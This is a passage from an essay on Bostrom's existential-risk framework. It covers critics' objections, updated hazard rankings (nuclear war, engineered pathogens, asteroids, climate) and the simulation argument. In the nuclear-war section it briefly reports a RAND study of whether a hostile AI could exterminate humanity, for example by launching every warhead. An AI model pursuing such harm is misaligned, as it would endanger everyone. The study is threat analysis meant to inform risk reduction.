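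This criticism fits the arguments in Bostrom's 2013 article better than his moral commitments. He said in the article that he would not try to settle which moral theory is correct, and he assumed for simplicity that the value of lives can be added up, whenever they occur. But his definition of permanent stagnation depends on technological maturity whether or not readers accept that assumption.

Cremer and Kemp cite two surveys to show that the three beliefs are unusual. In one, 23.6 per cent of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. In the other, a 2007 survey of the World Transhumanist Association, 90 per cent of the 760 respondents were men and the median age was between 30 and 33. Neither survey measured what the public thinks about technological stagnation, and Cremer and Kemp admit that nobody knows how many people would accept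 transhumanist ideas if asked.

The critics also accept that an unpopular view may be correct, but they object that a small group with unusual values has gained influence over decisions that affect everyone. They point to wealthy donors, a United Nations report that mentions existential risk, and advice given to the British government. A research field can be useful without being representative, but the objection is stronger when its members recommend policies that others would have to live with, such as Bostrom's proposal to use force as a last resort.

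Torres argues that no "facts of the matter" can settle what humanity's potential is. A transhumanist may measure it by technological and economic growth. An anarcho-primitivist might say that humanity would reach its potential by giving up farming and returning to hunting and gathering. Someone else might prefer to measure national happiness, as Bhutan does. Torres allows that some arguments for these positions are better than others, so the disagreement may still have a right answer. But more information about technology or the environment would not be enough to find it.

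Ord proposed postponing the question of what humanity should do with its future until existential risk is low, and then considering it in a "Long Reflection". Cremer and Kemp reply that people must already have some idea of humanity's potential to know which risks to reduce. For example, Ord counts a permanent return to life without agriculture as an existential catastrophe, but someone who cares most about freedom or equality may not see why it would be one. Cremer and Kemp make an exception for extinction, which most people would agree to avoid. They also credit Bostrom with stating his transhumanist values openly, which makes them easier to challenge than values hidden behind an abstract word like "potential".

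Cremer and Kemp recommend studying the probability of extinction and global catastrophe separately from the ethics of extinction and of different kinds of society. They note that journalists have repeatedly reported Ord's estimate of a one-in-six chance of existential catastrophe as a chance of extinction. Their proposal would separate the two estimates. But researchers would still have to study permanent tyranny, which people can survive, and deciding which regimes to include requires a moral judgement. Cremer and Kemp suggest starting with dystopias that most moral theories reject.

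### Atrocities below the threshold

In *Endgame Philosophy*, Joshua Schuster and Derek Woods object that Bostrom's threshold is too high. It excludes genocide, the enslavement of whole populations and every epidemic so far, because humanity as a whole survived them. They cite the Potawatomi scholar Kyle Powys Whyte, who points out that Indigenous peoples have already endured much of what others fear from climate change, including ecosystem collapse, forced relocation and cultural disintegration.

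Schuster and Woods criticize in particular a passage in which Bostrom, after listing disasters such as the world wars, smallpox and the Black Death, wrote that for humankind as a whole even the worst are "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". He began that sentence by calling these events tragic for the people affected. In the next, which Schuster and Woods do not quote, he explained that the disasters had not significantly changed the total amount of human suffering or happiness, or determined the long-term fate of the species. Shortly before the passage, he had written that calling a risk endurable does not make it acceptable. Schuster and Woods grant that he is not denying past suffering.

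In context, Bostrom is comparing scale, not dismissing the victims, but both parts of his explanation are open to doubt. The Second World War killed perhaps 70 million people, less than a thousandth of everyone who has ever lived. But deaths are a poor measure of suffering, and smallpox and plague returned for centuries. On the fate of the species, Cremer and Kemp consider it one of history's great unanswered questions whether a single global catastrophe could change humanity's course.

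In 2013 Bostrom made a similar point with a graph of world population, on which the world wars, the Spanish flu and the Holocaust barely show. Schuster and Woods say he used it to confirm his view of what is truly existential. However, he went on to write that an existential catastrophe would be especially bad mainly because of the loss of the future, not because of a sharp drop on such a graph.

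The narrowness of the category matters because Bostrom used it to set priorities. He warned against spending scarce altruism on "feel-good projects of suboptimal efficacy". In a note to the same article, he suggested that people who became more concerned about existential risk might become less concerned about smaller risks, such as a terrorist attack that kills a few thousand people. He offered this as a way to stop governments from exploiting a general rise in fear. The suggestion supports the critics' claim that the classification affects how much attention victims of smaller disasters receive.

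Schuster and Woods argue that genocide threatens everyone because its perpetrators want to remake humanity permanently. Bostrom's definition can accommodate part of this argument, since it covers regimes that nobody could ever overthrow. It does not cover a genocide whose perpetrators are certain to fail in that aim.

### People who might never be born

Bostrom's 2013 estimate of what is at stake counts possible future people equally with those alive now. Under a person-affecting view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody, and people who never exist have no claim to be born. This changes the numbers enormously. If only the roughly eight billion people now alive count, the reduction of a millionth of a percentage point that Bostrom valued at 100 million lives is worth

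10⁻⁸ × 8 billion = 80 lives.

Reducing extinction risk by one percentage point would still be worth 80 million lives, so people who hold this view have good reason to prevent extinction. But they can no longer say that tiny reductions matter more than almost anything else. They also have less reason to worry about stagnation, because the only loss they count is the benefits that people now alive would have lived to enjoy.

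Bostrom's partial answer is that people who live to see technological maturity might have extremely long lives, so they would have a personal interest in how well humanity uses its resources over billions of years. This doesn't apply to people who will die before then. If many people alive today could live to see technological maturity, the same view would give them a strong reason to hurry.

*Existential risk is badly named*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that most people reject the theories that make technological maturity an important goal. Putting stagnation and extinction under one name may therefore weaken the case for preventing extinction. The post's description of maturity as a means of maximizing the number of conscious beings is too narrow, because people might also want advanced technology to cure disease or to help wild animals, a possibility Bostrom mentions.

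In a blog post, Goff (2025) points to averagism, the view that the average well-being of a population matters most, as another challenge to Bostrom's assumptions. Suppose 100 billion people have lived so far with an average well-being of 5. If another 10¹⁶ people live equally good lives, the average stays at 5, just as it would if humanity went extinct now. If their average were 50, the overall average would rise to almost 50. An averagist who counted everyone across history would therefore see little difference between extinction and a permanent plateau at the present quality of life. This supports Bostrom's decision to group the two, though for a reason he does not give.

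### Preventing suffering first

Other people think that preventing suffering matters much more than creating happiness. In *Uncertainty About the Expected Moral Value of the Long Term*, Rozendal (2019) considers how to judge humanity's future when we are unsure whether to accept such an asymmetric view or totalism, which gives happiness and suffering equal weight.

Imagine a future with 100 units of happiness and 10 units of suffering. For a totalist it is worth 90. For someone who gives suffering 20 times as much weight, it is worth 100 − 200, or −100, so extinction would be better. Someone who thought each view equally likely to be right, and was willing to compare their units, would value this future at

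0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × (−100) = −5.

That person would need to be about 53 per cent confident in totalism for the future to be worth having. Philosophers disagree about whether units from different moral theories are comparable, and real futures could contain much more or less suffering than the example assumes. But the example shows that a large future does not automatically favour survival, since making it a million times larger would multiply both the gain and the loss by a million.

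### The appeal to many moral traditions

Bostrom replied in 2013 that existential catastrophe looks bad from many moral perspectives, not just utilitarianism. Besides Adams's loyalty to the shared human project, he cited the frustration of people's strong preferences, a duty to pass on what earlier generations left, and religious objections to destroying God's creation. He also appealed to the ordinary intuition that if a small genocide is wrong and a large one no less wrong, killing everybody is presumably wrong too.

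These arguments are convincing for extinction but give less support for including stagnation. A peaceful society without advanced technology could preserve its inheritance, respect creation and avoid killing anyone. Adams's project includes the endless pursuit of knowledge, which a permanent halt might frustrate, but it also includes justice, peace, art and raising children.

Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, asks whether such an extinction would be bad and why. The reasons determine whether the argument also applies to stagnation. Cremer and Kemp cite the philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, who thinks extinction would be wrong because of the suffering and trauma it could cause, not because it would prevent future people from being born. A society that stopped developing would not necessarily cause suffering or trauma.

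Goff adds that other moral theories may give people a reason to reduce existential risk without making it an overriding priority. Bostrom had already conceded that the priority of reducing it may vary substantially between theories, citing James Lenman, who thinks it largely doesn't matter when humanity goes extinct, provided it is not too soon.

Bostrom also argued that most people in the world would probably favour reducing existential risk after careful deliberation. This addresses the complaint that his values are unrepresentative, but only by predicting the result of deliberation that has not happened. Cremer and Kemp want researchers to find out through surveys and public deliberation. The studies they cite found some support for adding people to the population and some agreement between the public and experts, but answers depended on context and how researchers framed the questions.

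### Keeping options open

Bostrom's other main reply is that people may not yet know what a good future would be, so they should preserve their descendants' ability to find out and act on it. He thinks this requires better judgement, better coordination, more powerful technology, and values that do not become corrupted.

The argument is a good reason not to rule out posthumanity *permanently*. Someone who doubts that posthuman life would be better can still agree that later generations should be free to reconsider. The argument is a weaker reason to insist on reaching technological maturity. A society that kept refusing enhancement but could always change its mind would still have the option of posthumanity, although under the 2013 definition it would eventually count as stagnant.

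Bostrom thinks humanity cannot safely stay at its current stage of development. He compares humanity to a rocket in mid-air. If it hovers to save fuel, it will eventually fall, so it should use more fuel to reach space, where it can travel for a very long time. Cremer and Kemp would dispute the assumption that humanity has no safe alternative to going further.

Critics also object that people cannot keep every option open. Preventing a dystopia means ruling out some futures, and choosing between strategies often means giving up something that others value. Moral uncertainty is a reason to make such choices carefully, but people still have to make them using the values they have now.

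For someone who puts suffering first, the option-value argument is stronger than it may seem. Extinction is irreversible, whereas a surviving civilization could later decide that existence was a mistake. Bostrom even wrote that humanity should ideally acquire the means of "collective euthanasia", in the unlikely event that long deliberation favoured it, but only once it was wise enough not to use them by mistake. In the earlier example, suppose that if the asymmetric view is right, there is a probability q that future people will recognize this and avoid the bad future entirely. The expected value becomes

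0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × (1 − q) × (−100) = −5 + 50q,

which is positive if q is more than 10 per cent. However, the people suffering might not be the ones in power, and rulers who benefited from a cruel system might understand the argument and carry on. The reply therefore depends on the kind of civilization that survives.

### A catastrophe that need not be bad

In Bostrom's 2013 usage, an existential catastrophe need not be bad, so people can call a billion years of peaceful stagnation an existential catastrophe and still believe it would be a good future. He also says that the criteria for human extinction and permanent stagnation are purely descriptive, and that only flawed realization and subsequent ruination require value judgements.

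But describing an outcome as an existential catastrophe does not by itself give anyone a reason to prevent it. Maxipok makes sense only if existential catastrophes are usually very bad. Whether stagnation is very bad depends on the value of the technology people would forgo. Bostrom argues separately that mature technology would be valuable because of the number and quality of lives it could support. His critics can accept his definition and still reject that argument.

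## Are the causes of extinction and collapse rightly listed and ranked?

The argument over stagnation is about which outcomes count as disasters, not which events could bring them about. Bostrom ranked the bangs by how likely he thought each was to cause extinction, which is different from how often it happens or how many people it would kill. The probability has two factors:

P(extinction) = P(event) × P(extinction if the event happens).

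An influenza pandemic is likely to happen but very unlikely to cause extinction if it does, while the reverse is true of a large asteroid impact. Two of Bostrom's bangs, the shutdown of a simulation and a badly programmed superintelligence, depend on separate arguments.

Two recent reviews cover most of the others. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025) surveys research on what could kill everyone and how likely it is. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) assesses six threats. The research organization RAND produced it for the US government after Congress required such a study in 2022.

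### Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology

In Bostrom's first scenario, someone deliberately releases self-copying robots, which could eat, poison or burn the biosphere, or block out the sun. Bostrom thought such a robot would be considerably easier to build than a defence against it, which would have to work worldwide, like an immune system. He therefore expected a period of vulnerability, during which governments would have to keep the technology away from anyone willing to use it.

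War between states would be a danger even if the defences worked. Bostrom relied here on Gubrud, who thought the incentives to keep arming and to strike first would be even stronger than with nuclear weapons. Predicting such an arms race would not necessarily prevent it, because people predicted the nuclear one and it still happened.

Nobody has built molecular nanotechnology. ÓhÉigeartaigh lists atomically precise manufacturing among technologies that are theoretical and undeveloped, and Congress did not include it in the six threats. For the first scenario to end in extinction, the technology must prove feasible, someone must design robots that can multiply outdoors, someone must release them, and the defences must fail. If each step had a 50 per cent chance, given the ones before it, the chance of all four would be 0.5⁴, or about 6 per cent. At 20 per cent each, it would be 0.16 per cent.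 Bostrom set no deadline, so slow progress does not refute his ranking. But he ranked a weapon that might be impossible above nuclear weapons, which already existed in the thousands.

### Nuclear war

Bostrom ranked nuclear war second. He noted that its effects on the climate were poorly understood, and that future arsenals might be larger than those of the Cold War. The world had about two thousand tonnes of plutonium, some ten times the amount in warheads. The number of warheads peaked at over 70,000 in the 1980s and has continued to fall since 2002, to about 12,500 in 2023. ÓhÉigeartaigh still sees reason for concern, citing worse relations between nuclear powers and the failure to renew arms-control treaties.

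The main danger to people far from the explosions is still the nuclear winter that Sagan described. Its severity depends on how high the soot from burning cities rises. Rain and settling remove soot from the lower atmosphere within days or weeks, but soot in the stratosphere can stay for years. The US National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) found that nobody knows well how much of a modern city would burn, whether separate fires would merge into firestorms, or how high the smoke would go. Estimates of famine depend on estimates of soot, so they are even less certain.

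The committee also criticized older studies that assumed wars with tens of thousands of powerful warheads. Its own scenario for a large war has 2,000, and it thought countries would probably use about half their arsenals. But 2,000 is at the top of the range in which Sagan placed the threshold for nuclear winter.

Estimates of the death toll from a nuclear war vary with assumptions about how much soot would form and spread. Xia and colleagues calculated in 2022 that more than two billion people could die after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than five billion after one between Russia and the United States. Reisner and colleagues had predicted in 2019 that less soot would form and spread, and that the effects would be milder. If Xia and colleagues are right, Bostrom was too quick to exclude a war between India and Pakistan from the existential risks, because that many deaths might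 threaten civilization far beyond the cities hit.

Researchers have also returned to Schell's fear of ultraviolet light. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) uses existing simulations of a regional war that produces 5 million tonnes of soot and a global one that produces 150 million. It estimates that even the regional war would cause thousands of extra deaths from skin cancer, and that these deaths would continue for a century because exposure permanently raises a person's risk. This is serious harm but far short of extinction, though the estimate covers only skin cancer in the United States, China and Russia, and not the damage to crops and ocean life that worried Schell.

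ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly. Michael Vermeer, a RAND scientist, reached the same view in his 2025 *Scientific American* opinion piece, *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, after his team studied whether a hostile AI could exterminate people by existing means. He wrote that even if the AI launched every warhead, people would be too numerous and widely spread to target directly, the fires would produce less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs, and there would be too few warheads to irradiate all usable farmland. Willis and colleagues, also at RAND, say severe ecological damage could result in extinction. This is compatible with Vermeer's view, since he says only that survival is most likely. But nuclear war's high place on Bostrom's list now rests largely on the possibility of extinction that nobody can rule out.

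Specialists disagree about how much a nuclear war would cool the climate, partly because the measurements are missing and partly, according to Ross (2025) in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, because of where they work. Scientists at universities and civilian agencies have generally predicted severe cooling, while those at the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons have generally predicted milder effects. The laboratories have an interest in the answer, because threatening a first strike makes less sense if a successful one would also starve the country that launched it. Many of the civilian scientists want nuclear strategy to change.

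These interests may explain which uncertainties each group emphasizes, but they are not evidence of how high the smoke would rise. The groups agree on part of the science. Johns Hopkins APL (2023), a laboratory that does research for the US military, describes the basic mechanism as well understood and accepted, but adds that nuclear winter has had little if any influence on American strategy. A United Nations panel is due to publish a study in 2027.

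Despite his 1947 warning, Teller argued in the 1980s that too much was uncertain to know how a nuclear war would alter the climate. He saw this as a reason to doubt Sagan's warnings, while Bostrom considers uncertainty enough to make nuclear war an existential risk. Better models might show how large the effect would be, but he and Bostrom would still disagree about what to do in the meantime.

### Engineered pathogens

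Bostrom feared that a tyrant, terrorist or "lunatic" would create a virus that combined a high death rate with a long delay before symptoms, so that carriers would travel and infect others before anyone knew there was an epidemic. As evidence that this could happen, he cited an accident in which Australian researchers, trying to make a contraceptive virus to control mice, produced a form of mousepox that killed every unvaccinated mouse and half of the vaccinated ones. Mousepox does not affect humans, but scientists suspected that a similar change would make smallpox deadlier. The researchers published their results in 2001, and Bostrom doubted that open research programmes could keep such dangerous information from spreading.

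Bostrom's concern looks better founded now. ÓhÉigeartaigh describes how advances in biology are reducing the money, skill and equipment needed to make dangerous agents. People willing to kill nearly everyone are rare but do exist. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which hoped to wipe out everyone except its own members, tried to weaponize anthrax and carried out nerve agent attacks.

In 2024 a group of leading biologists called for a halt to research on making mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in all existing life. Predators and immune systems recognize molecules partly by their shape, so the bacteria might escape both and infect people, animals and plants. Isolation would protect people from a virus that needs human carriers, but might not from bacteria that spread through soil and water.

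An extremely lethal disease would still probably leave survivors. A pathogen that killed 99.99 per cent of eight billion people would leave 800,000, and Vermeer says a few thousand could eventually revive the species. He thinks someone could probably design a combination of pathogens that killed nearly everyone infected, but that isolated communities would be hard to reach. In 2017, Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie called the chance of extinction primarily from an engineered agent "extremely low". Ord put it as high as 1 in 30 for the coming century, an estimate others have criticized as too high. Willis and colleagues found little evidence for assessing either laboratory accidents or deliberate attacks, so the ranking depends mostly on how one expects biotechnology to develop. Bostrom placed engineered agents fifth, but they now have a better claim than nanotechnology to a high place,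 because biologists can already modify viruses.

### Gray goo

Bostrom ranked the accidental release of self-copying robots sixth because engineers could prevent it. They could avoid self-copying, keep the robots in sealed containers, make them depend on a chemical not found in nature, or design them so that almost any mutation would disable them. He worried that military pressure might lead people to neglect these precautions, just as nuclear arsenals on alert create a risk of accidental war that peaceful reactors do not.

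Drexler, whose work had done much to spread the idea of runaway self-copying robots, later played it down. In 2004 he and Chris Phoenix published "Safe Exponential Manufacturing", which argued that machines that do not copy themselves can build things atom by atom more simply and efficiently. In *You have been 'grey gooed'* (Drexler 2004), he complained that talk of runaway robots had hampered public debate and distracted people from serious issues such as strategic competition. If manufacturing does not need self-copying robots, ordinary manufacturers have little reason to build something that could escape. An attacker might still want them, so this argument weakens Bostrom's sixth hazard, accidental misuse of nanotechnology, more than his first, deliberate misuse. It also leaves the danger of a nanotechnological arms race, which does not require robots that could consume the biosphere.

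### Unforeseen causes and physics experiments

Bostrom placed unforeseen causes seventh, above every natural hazard on the list. He left out foreseen hazards such as supernovae and loss of biodiversity because he thought them too unlikely to kill everyone. ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks it plausible that technologies nobody has yet developed pose the greatest direct risk of extinction. Bostrom's 2002 list does not mention mirror bacteria, for example. Nobody can study unknown causes directly, so any rank for them is little more than a guess based on how many dangers recent technology has produced.

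Physics disasters come eighth. Bostrom describes three, all caused by experiments in which particles collide at high energy:

- The vacuum of space might not be in its lowest energy state. An experiment could tip it into a lower one, creating a bubble that expanded at the speed of light and destroyed everything in its path.
- A collision could create a stable fragment of hypothetical "strange" matter, called a strangelet, that converted ordinary matter on contact.
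- A collision could create a tiny black hole that sank into the Earth and consumed it.

The main reassurance about particle colliders is that cosmic rays, fast particles from space, already collide at much higher energies without destroying anything. But two collider beams can meet head-on and leave slow-moving products, whereas a cosmic ray hitting a stationary target usually leaves fast ones, which might escape the Earth. The argument is therefore stronger against disturbing the vacuum, which any sufficiently energetic collision should do if that is possible, than against strangelets or black holes. Bostrom made the general point that factors other than energy might matter.

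According to the astronomer Martin Rees, the most favoured theories imply that present experiments carry no risk, although some alternatives allow for it. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites published estimates between 2 × 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁵ for the probability of a catastrophe at the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York State. With eight billion people alive, these correspond to 160 and 80,000 expected deaths, so a risk that looks negligible as a percentage may matter a great deal.

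### Natural disease, impacts and eruptions

Bostrom was right to rank natural disease below engineered agents. He asked what would have happened if AIDS had been as contagious as the common cold, and Willis and colleagues found strong evidence that natural pandemics will become more common. But ÓhÉigeartaigh knows of no credible account of how a natural pandemic could cause extinction by itself. Influenza killed between 1 and 5 per cent of the world's population in 1918. Epidemics brought by Europeans may have killed 90 per cent of the indigenous population of the Americas, but they left survivors. Disease contributed to only 3.7 per cent of the known extinctions of other species between 1500 and 2008.

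He placed asteroid and comet impacts tenth, estimating that a body at least 1 km across hits the Earth about once every 500,000 years. That gives a chance of 1 in 5,000 per century. In 2002 astronomers had catalogued only a small fraction of the potentially hazardous bodies. They have since identified the paths of 95 per cent of asteroids larger than 1 km, and Ord put the chance of such an impact in the coming century at about 1 in 120,000. If the known asteroids pose no threat, the undiscovered 5 per cent leave roughly

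0.05 × 1/5,000 = 1/100,000,

which is close to Ord's figure. The asteroids are on the same paths as before, but the risk in Bostrom's subjective sense has fallen by more than nine-tenths because astronomers know where they are. Most impacts above the 1 km threshold would also be too small to kill everyone. Researchers disagree about whether people would survive even a body of about 10 km, like the one that struck when the dinosaurs died out. Willis and colleagues still describe methods of deflecting an asteroid as experimental.

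Bostrom left supervolcanoes off his list, though they erupt far more often than large asteroids hit. Willis and colleagues put the annual probability of a supereruption at 6.7 × 10⁻⁵, or about one every 15,000 years, compared with one impact by a 3 km body every 10 million years. On these figures, supereruptions are about 670 times as frequent. If a 3 km impact had a 10 per cent chance of causing extinction, a supereruption would need only a 0.015 per cent chance to pose the same overall risk.

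Bostrom's exclusion of supervolcanoes is defensible only if each eruption is very unlikely to cause extinction, and there is some evidence for that. Researchers once thought that the Toba eruption 74,000 years ago nearly wiped out humans, but newer evidence makes this unlikely, and volcanologists doubt that a single eruption could do it. Eruptions as large as Toba are also rarer than supereruptions in general, with estimates ranging from one every 60,000 years to one every 6 million years. Even so, if impacts belonged on the list, supervolcanoes did too, because they might be as great a hazard.

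### Runaway warming

The last bang on Bostrom's list is a self-reinforcing release of greenhouse gases, like the process that may have left Venus with a temperature of about 450 °C. He hoped people would have the technology to stop it before it became truly dangerous.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate science, estimates that doubling carbon dioxide from its pre-industrial level would likely warm the planet by 2.5–4 °C. This range is narrower than its earlier estimates, which makes some of the worst outcomes less likely. Willis and colleagues put the probability of warming above 4 °C at less than 1 per cent, but say such warming could be catastrophic. Feedbacks remain uncertain. Thawing permafrost could release methane, and one model found that low clouds might break up at a carbon dioxide concentration of 1,300 parts per million,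 adding another 8 °C. Even that would fall far short of conditions on Venus.

Ord and MacAskill concluded that the direct risk of extinction from climate change is very low. In a 2022 paper, Kemp and colleagues in effect replied that the worst outcomes are "dangerously unexplored". Much of this disagreement is about what to count. Ord and MacAskill's conclusion covers only deaths that warming would cause directly, while Kemp and colleagues include the ways it might worsen other threats. For example, crop failures could increase the danger of war between nuclear powers. Climate change ranks low if the resulting deaths are attributed to nuclear war, but higher if the ranking is based on how much safer the world would be without warming. The second approach is better for deciding how much to spend on preventing warming, but it makes hazards overlap, so their probabilities can't simply be added.

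Bostrom also missed a deliberate version of this hazard. Vermeer says ordinary warming would leave habitable places, perhaps near the poles, but that some industrial gases trap heat much more effectively than carbon dioxide and last for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred million tonnes could make the whole planet uninhabitable. This could not happen by accident, because someone would have to produce that much without being stopped. Still, these gases seem a more direct route to extinction than carbon dioxide, and they require no undiscovered physics.

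### Crunches without a collapse

Three of the crunches Bostrom named could happen without a collapse.

One listed cause is a world government that stops technological progress, which Bostrom imagined a religious or ecological movement might run. He added that other stable arrangements could have the same effect, since many regions still struggle to build institutions that support growth, and progress has often stopped or reversed for long periods. These examples show that stagnation is possible, but not that it could be permanent. Regions that stopped developing could later learn from neighbours or fall under their control. A single world order would have no neighbours, so its stagnation could not end this way.

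Bostrom gave no evidence for or against technological arrest, but said the crunches would need a closer look if development slowed substantially. ÓhÉigeartaigh notes that research increasingly suggests the world's population will peak and begin to fall this century. That could slow development by reducing the number of researchers, unless machines did more of the work, but slower progress would still fall far short of a permanent halt.

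The third crunch is "dysgenic" pressure, meaning selection that spreads supposedly undesirable inherited traits. Bostrom wrote that intellectual achievement and fertility seemed to be negatively correlated in some places, and that over a long period humans might evolve into a less intelligent but more fertile species. He gave three reasons to dismiss the danger. IQ scores had risen dramatically over the previous century, although it was unsettled whether this meant real gains in important abilities. Genetic engineering might soon let parents choose genes associated with intelligence and health. Natural evolution is also so slow that other developments would make the issue moot.

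Any genetic decline in intelligence would be slow. If parents scored on average one IQ point below their generation as a whole, and children inherited half of that difference, the average would fall by half a point per generation. A ten-point fall would take 20 generations, or about 500 years. These assumptions are generous to the theory, because the correlation Bostrom mentioned between intellectual achievement and fertility does not show that genetic selection is taking place. Intellectual achievement depends heavily on schooling, and people with less schooling may have more children for reasons unrelated to their genes.

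There is therefore a good case against listing "dysgenic" pressures at all. Bostrom left supervolcanoes off his list of bangs because he thought them too unlikely to kill everyone, and by his own account "dysgenic" pressures fail a similar test. Listing them as a threat to humanity also has a moral drawback, because it suggests that some people's children are a danger to everyone else. The idea comes from the eugenics movement, whose supporters used predictions of hereditary decline to justify sterilizing people against their will. Bostrom recommended no such policy and put the word in quotation marks, but the entry adds nothing to the list that would justify that suggestion.

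### Whether survivors could rebuild

Resource depletion, Bostrom's first crunch, matters only if survivors of some other disaster need the fuels and minerals their ancestors used up. Lewis Dartnell, who has written a book on rebuilding civilization, argues in *Re-making a post-apocalyptic world sans fossil fuels?* that people have already used the crude oil that is easiest to extract. Surviving solar panels would help for a while, but their output falls by about 1 per cent a year, so it would halve in about 70 years. Making new ones would require an industry the survivors no longer had.

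MacAskill recommended Dartnell's longer treatment, *Could we reboot a modern civilisation without fossil fuels?* (2015), and summarized it as concluding that reindustrializing without fossil fuels would be difficult. But it might be possible. Brazil, for example, still makes some of its iron with charcoal instead of coal. Charcoal comes from trees, which grow back, but the land available for them would limit how quickly industry could expand.

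Bostrom hoped that preserved information would make rebuilding easier. Alexander Rose, executive director of the Long Now Foundation, which is compiling a manual for civilization, pointed out that Roman aqueducts outlasted the empire, but that such things are worthless without a society to maintain them. But survivors would know that electricity and vaccines were possible, which the first inventors did not.

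People in several parts of the world took up farming independently, which suggests that survivors who lost agriculture could develop it again. But industrialization began only once and then spread, so we can't tell from history whether it was likely or a matter of luck.

If the survivors had a 10 per cent chance of reindustrializing in each thousand years, the chance that they would still have failed after 50,000 years would be 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 per cent. They would also have to survive that long. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues used the long survival of the genus *Homo* to estimate that the probability of extinction from natural hazards is less than 1 in 870,000 per year, which comes to less than 6 per cent over 50,000 years. Seth Baum has objected that the estimate ignores the fragility of modern civilization, but this matters less for people living much as their distant ancestors did.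 A shortage of fuel could still make the calculation of recovery too optimistic, because it would affect every attempt, and a thousand more years would not replace the easily extracted oil. The chance of a permanent collapse therefore depends on whether industry can grow without fossil fuels, which few researchers have studied in detail.

### Changes since 2002

Some of Bostrom's hazards have become more dangerous, while others only look less dangerous because people understand them better. The table combines both kinds of change, which fits his subjective definition of risk. The judgements for nuclear war, pandemics and climate change also draw on Willis and colleagues' finding that these risks appear likely to increase over the next decade.

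| Hazard | Change since 2002 | Main reason | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology | No clear change | The technology is still hypothetical | ÓhÉigeartaigh |
| Nuclear war | Risen in recent years | Fewer warheads, but worse relations and lapsed treaties | Willis and colleagues; ÓhÉigeartaigh |
| Engineered pathogens | Risen | Biotechnology is cheaper and easier to use | ÓhÉigeartaigh |
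| Gray goo | Fallen | Manufacturing does not require self-copying machines | Drexler |
| Physics experiments | No clear change | Favoured theories still imply no risk, but cannot exclude it | ÓhÉigeartaigh |
| Natural disease | Outbreaks more likely, extinction still very unlikely | Human activity brings people into contact with new diseases | Willis and colleagues; ÓhÉigeartaigh |
| Asteroid impact | Fallen | Astronomers have found most of the large asteroids | ÓhÉigeartaigh |
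| Supervolcanoes (not on Bostrom's list) | No change | Human activity does not affect them | Willis and colleagues |
| Climate change | Risen, though some extreme outcomes look less likely | Emissions continue, but estimates of the planet's response are narrower | Willis and colleagues; ÓhÉigeartaigh |
| Resource depletion after a collapse | Probably risen | People are still using up accessible fuels | *Re-making a post-apocalyptic world sans fossil fuels?* |

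## Does simulation shutdown belong on the list?

Bostrom ranked the shutdown of a simulation third among the bangs, below nuclear war and above a badly programmed superintelligence. If people are living inside a computer simulation, whoever runs it could switch it off, and everyone would cease to exist at once. He expected some readers to find it frivolous to list this beside nuclear war. He answered that people should judge hazards by reasons, not "untutored intuition", and that until someone refuted the case for the simulation hypothesis, leaving shutdown out would be "intellectually dishonest".

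Bostrom did not demand a refutation before leaving out supervolcanoes, which he simply thought too unlikely to kill everyone. By that standard, shutdown belongs on the list only if it is likely enough, and its likelihood has two factors:

P(shutdown) = P(we are simulated) × P(shutdown if we are simulated).

### Counting simulated people

Bostrom's case for the first factor is his simulation argument. He posted it online in May 2001 as *Are You Living In a Computer Simulation?* (Bostrom 2001), and The Philosophical Quarterly published it in 2003. He supposes that later civilizations may have vast computing power and use some of it for "ancestor simulations", detailed simulations of their ancestors. He also assumes that a program with the right structure would be conscious, as a brain is. The simulated people would then have experiences like ours and could not tell that they were simulated.

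Bostrom concludes that at least one of these statements is true:

- Almost no civilizations at our level survive to become posthuman.
- Almost no posthuman civilizations are interested in running ancestor simulations.
- Almost all people with experiences like ours live in simulations.

He reaches this conclusion by counting. Let fp be the fraction of civilizations at our level that become posthuman, fI the fraction of posthuman civilizations interested in running ancestor simulations, and N the average number of simulations that an interested civilization runs. Suppose that an average of H people live in a civilization before it becomes posthuman, and that each simulation contains the same number. Then for every civilization that arises, there are on average H unsimulated people and fp × fI × N × H simulated ones. H cancels out, so the fraction of people who are simulated is

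fsim = (fp × fI × N) / (fp × fI × N + 1).

Suppose one civilization in ten becomes posthuman, one in a hundred of those runs ancestor simulations, and each that does runs a million of them. Then 0.1 × 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 1,000, and fsim is 1,000/1,001, or about 99.9 per cent. A million may be far too low. In *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science*, the philosopher Preston Greene conservatively estimates that one advanced computer could simulate all of human history a million times every second.

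H cancels only if civilizations that run simulations had about as many people beforehand as civilizations that never run them. If those that never run them had vastly larger early populations, most people could be unsimulated even if N were enormous. Bostrom and Kulczycki published a correction to the argument in 2011, as the philosopher Teruji Thomas notes in *Simulation expectation*.

Bostrom gets from the fraction to what a person should believe by means of a "bland indifference principle":

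Cr(SIM | fsim = x) = x.

Cr is the confidence a rational person would have, SIM is the hypothesis that she is simulated, and the vertical bar means "given that". Bostrom compares this to having a stretch of DNA with no noticeable effects. If 60 per cent of people have it and you know nothing else relevant, you should be 60 per cent confident that you have it.

The simulation argument does not show that we are simulated, because someone could believe that posthuman civilizations are rare or uninterested in running simulations. A person who is 70 per cent confident that one of those is true should be about 30 per cent confident that she is simulated. According to Greene, Bostrom recommends dividing one's confidence roughly equally between the three possibilities, which makes the chance that we are simulated about one in three. Thomas thinks we are much more likely to be simulated than not.

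Bostrom also used the simulation argument in 2002 as evidence about humanity's prospects, alongside other indirect arguments. Someone who is sure that she is not simulated must accept that humanity will almost certainly never become posthuman, or that almost no posthuman civilization contains individuals who run many ancestor simulations. Bostrom called this conclusion pessimistic. It lowers the probability of a posthuman world full of free, wealthy individuals with human-like motives, because some of them would presumably run simulations.

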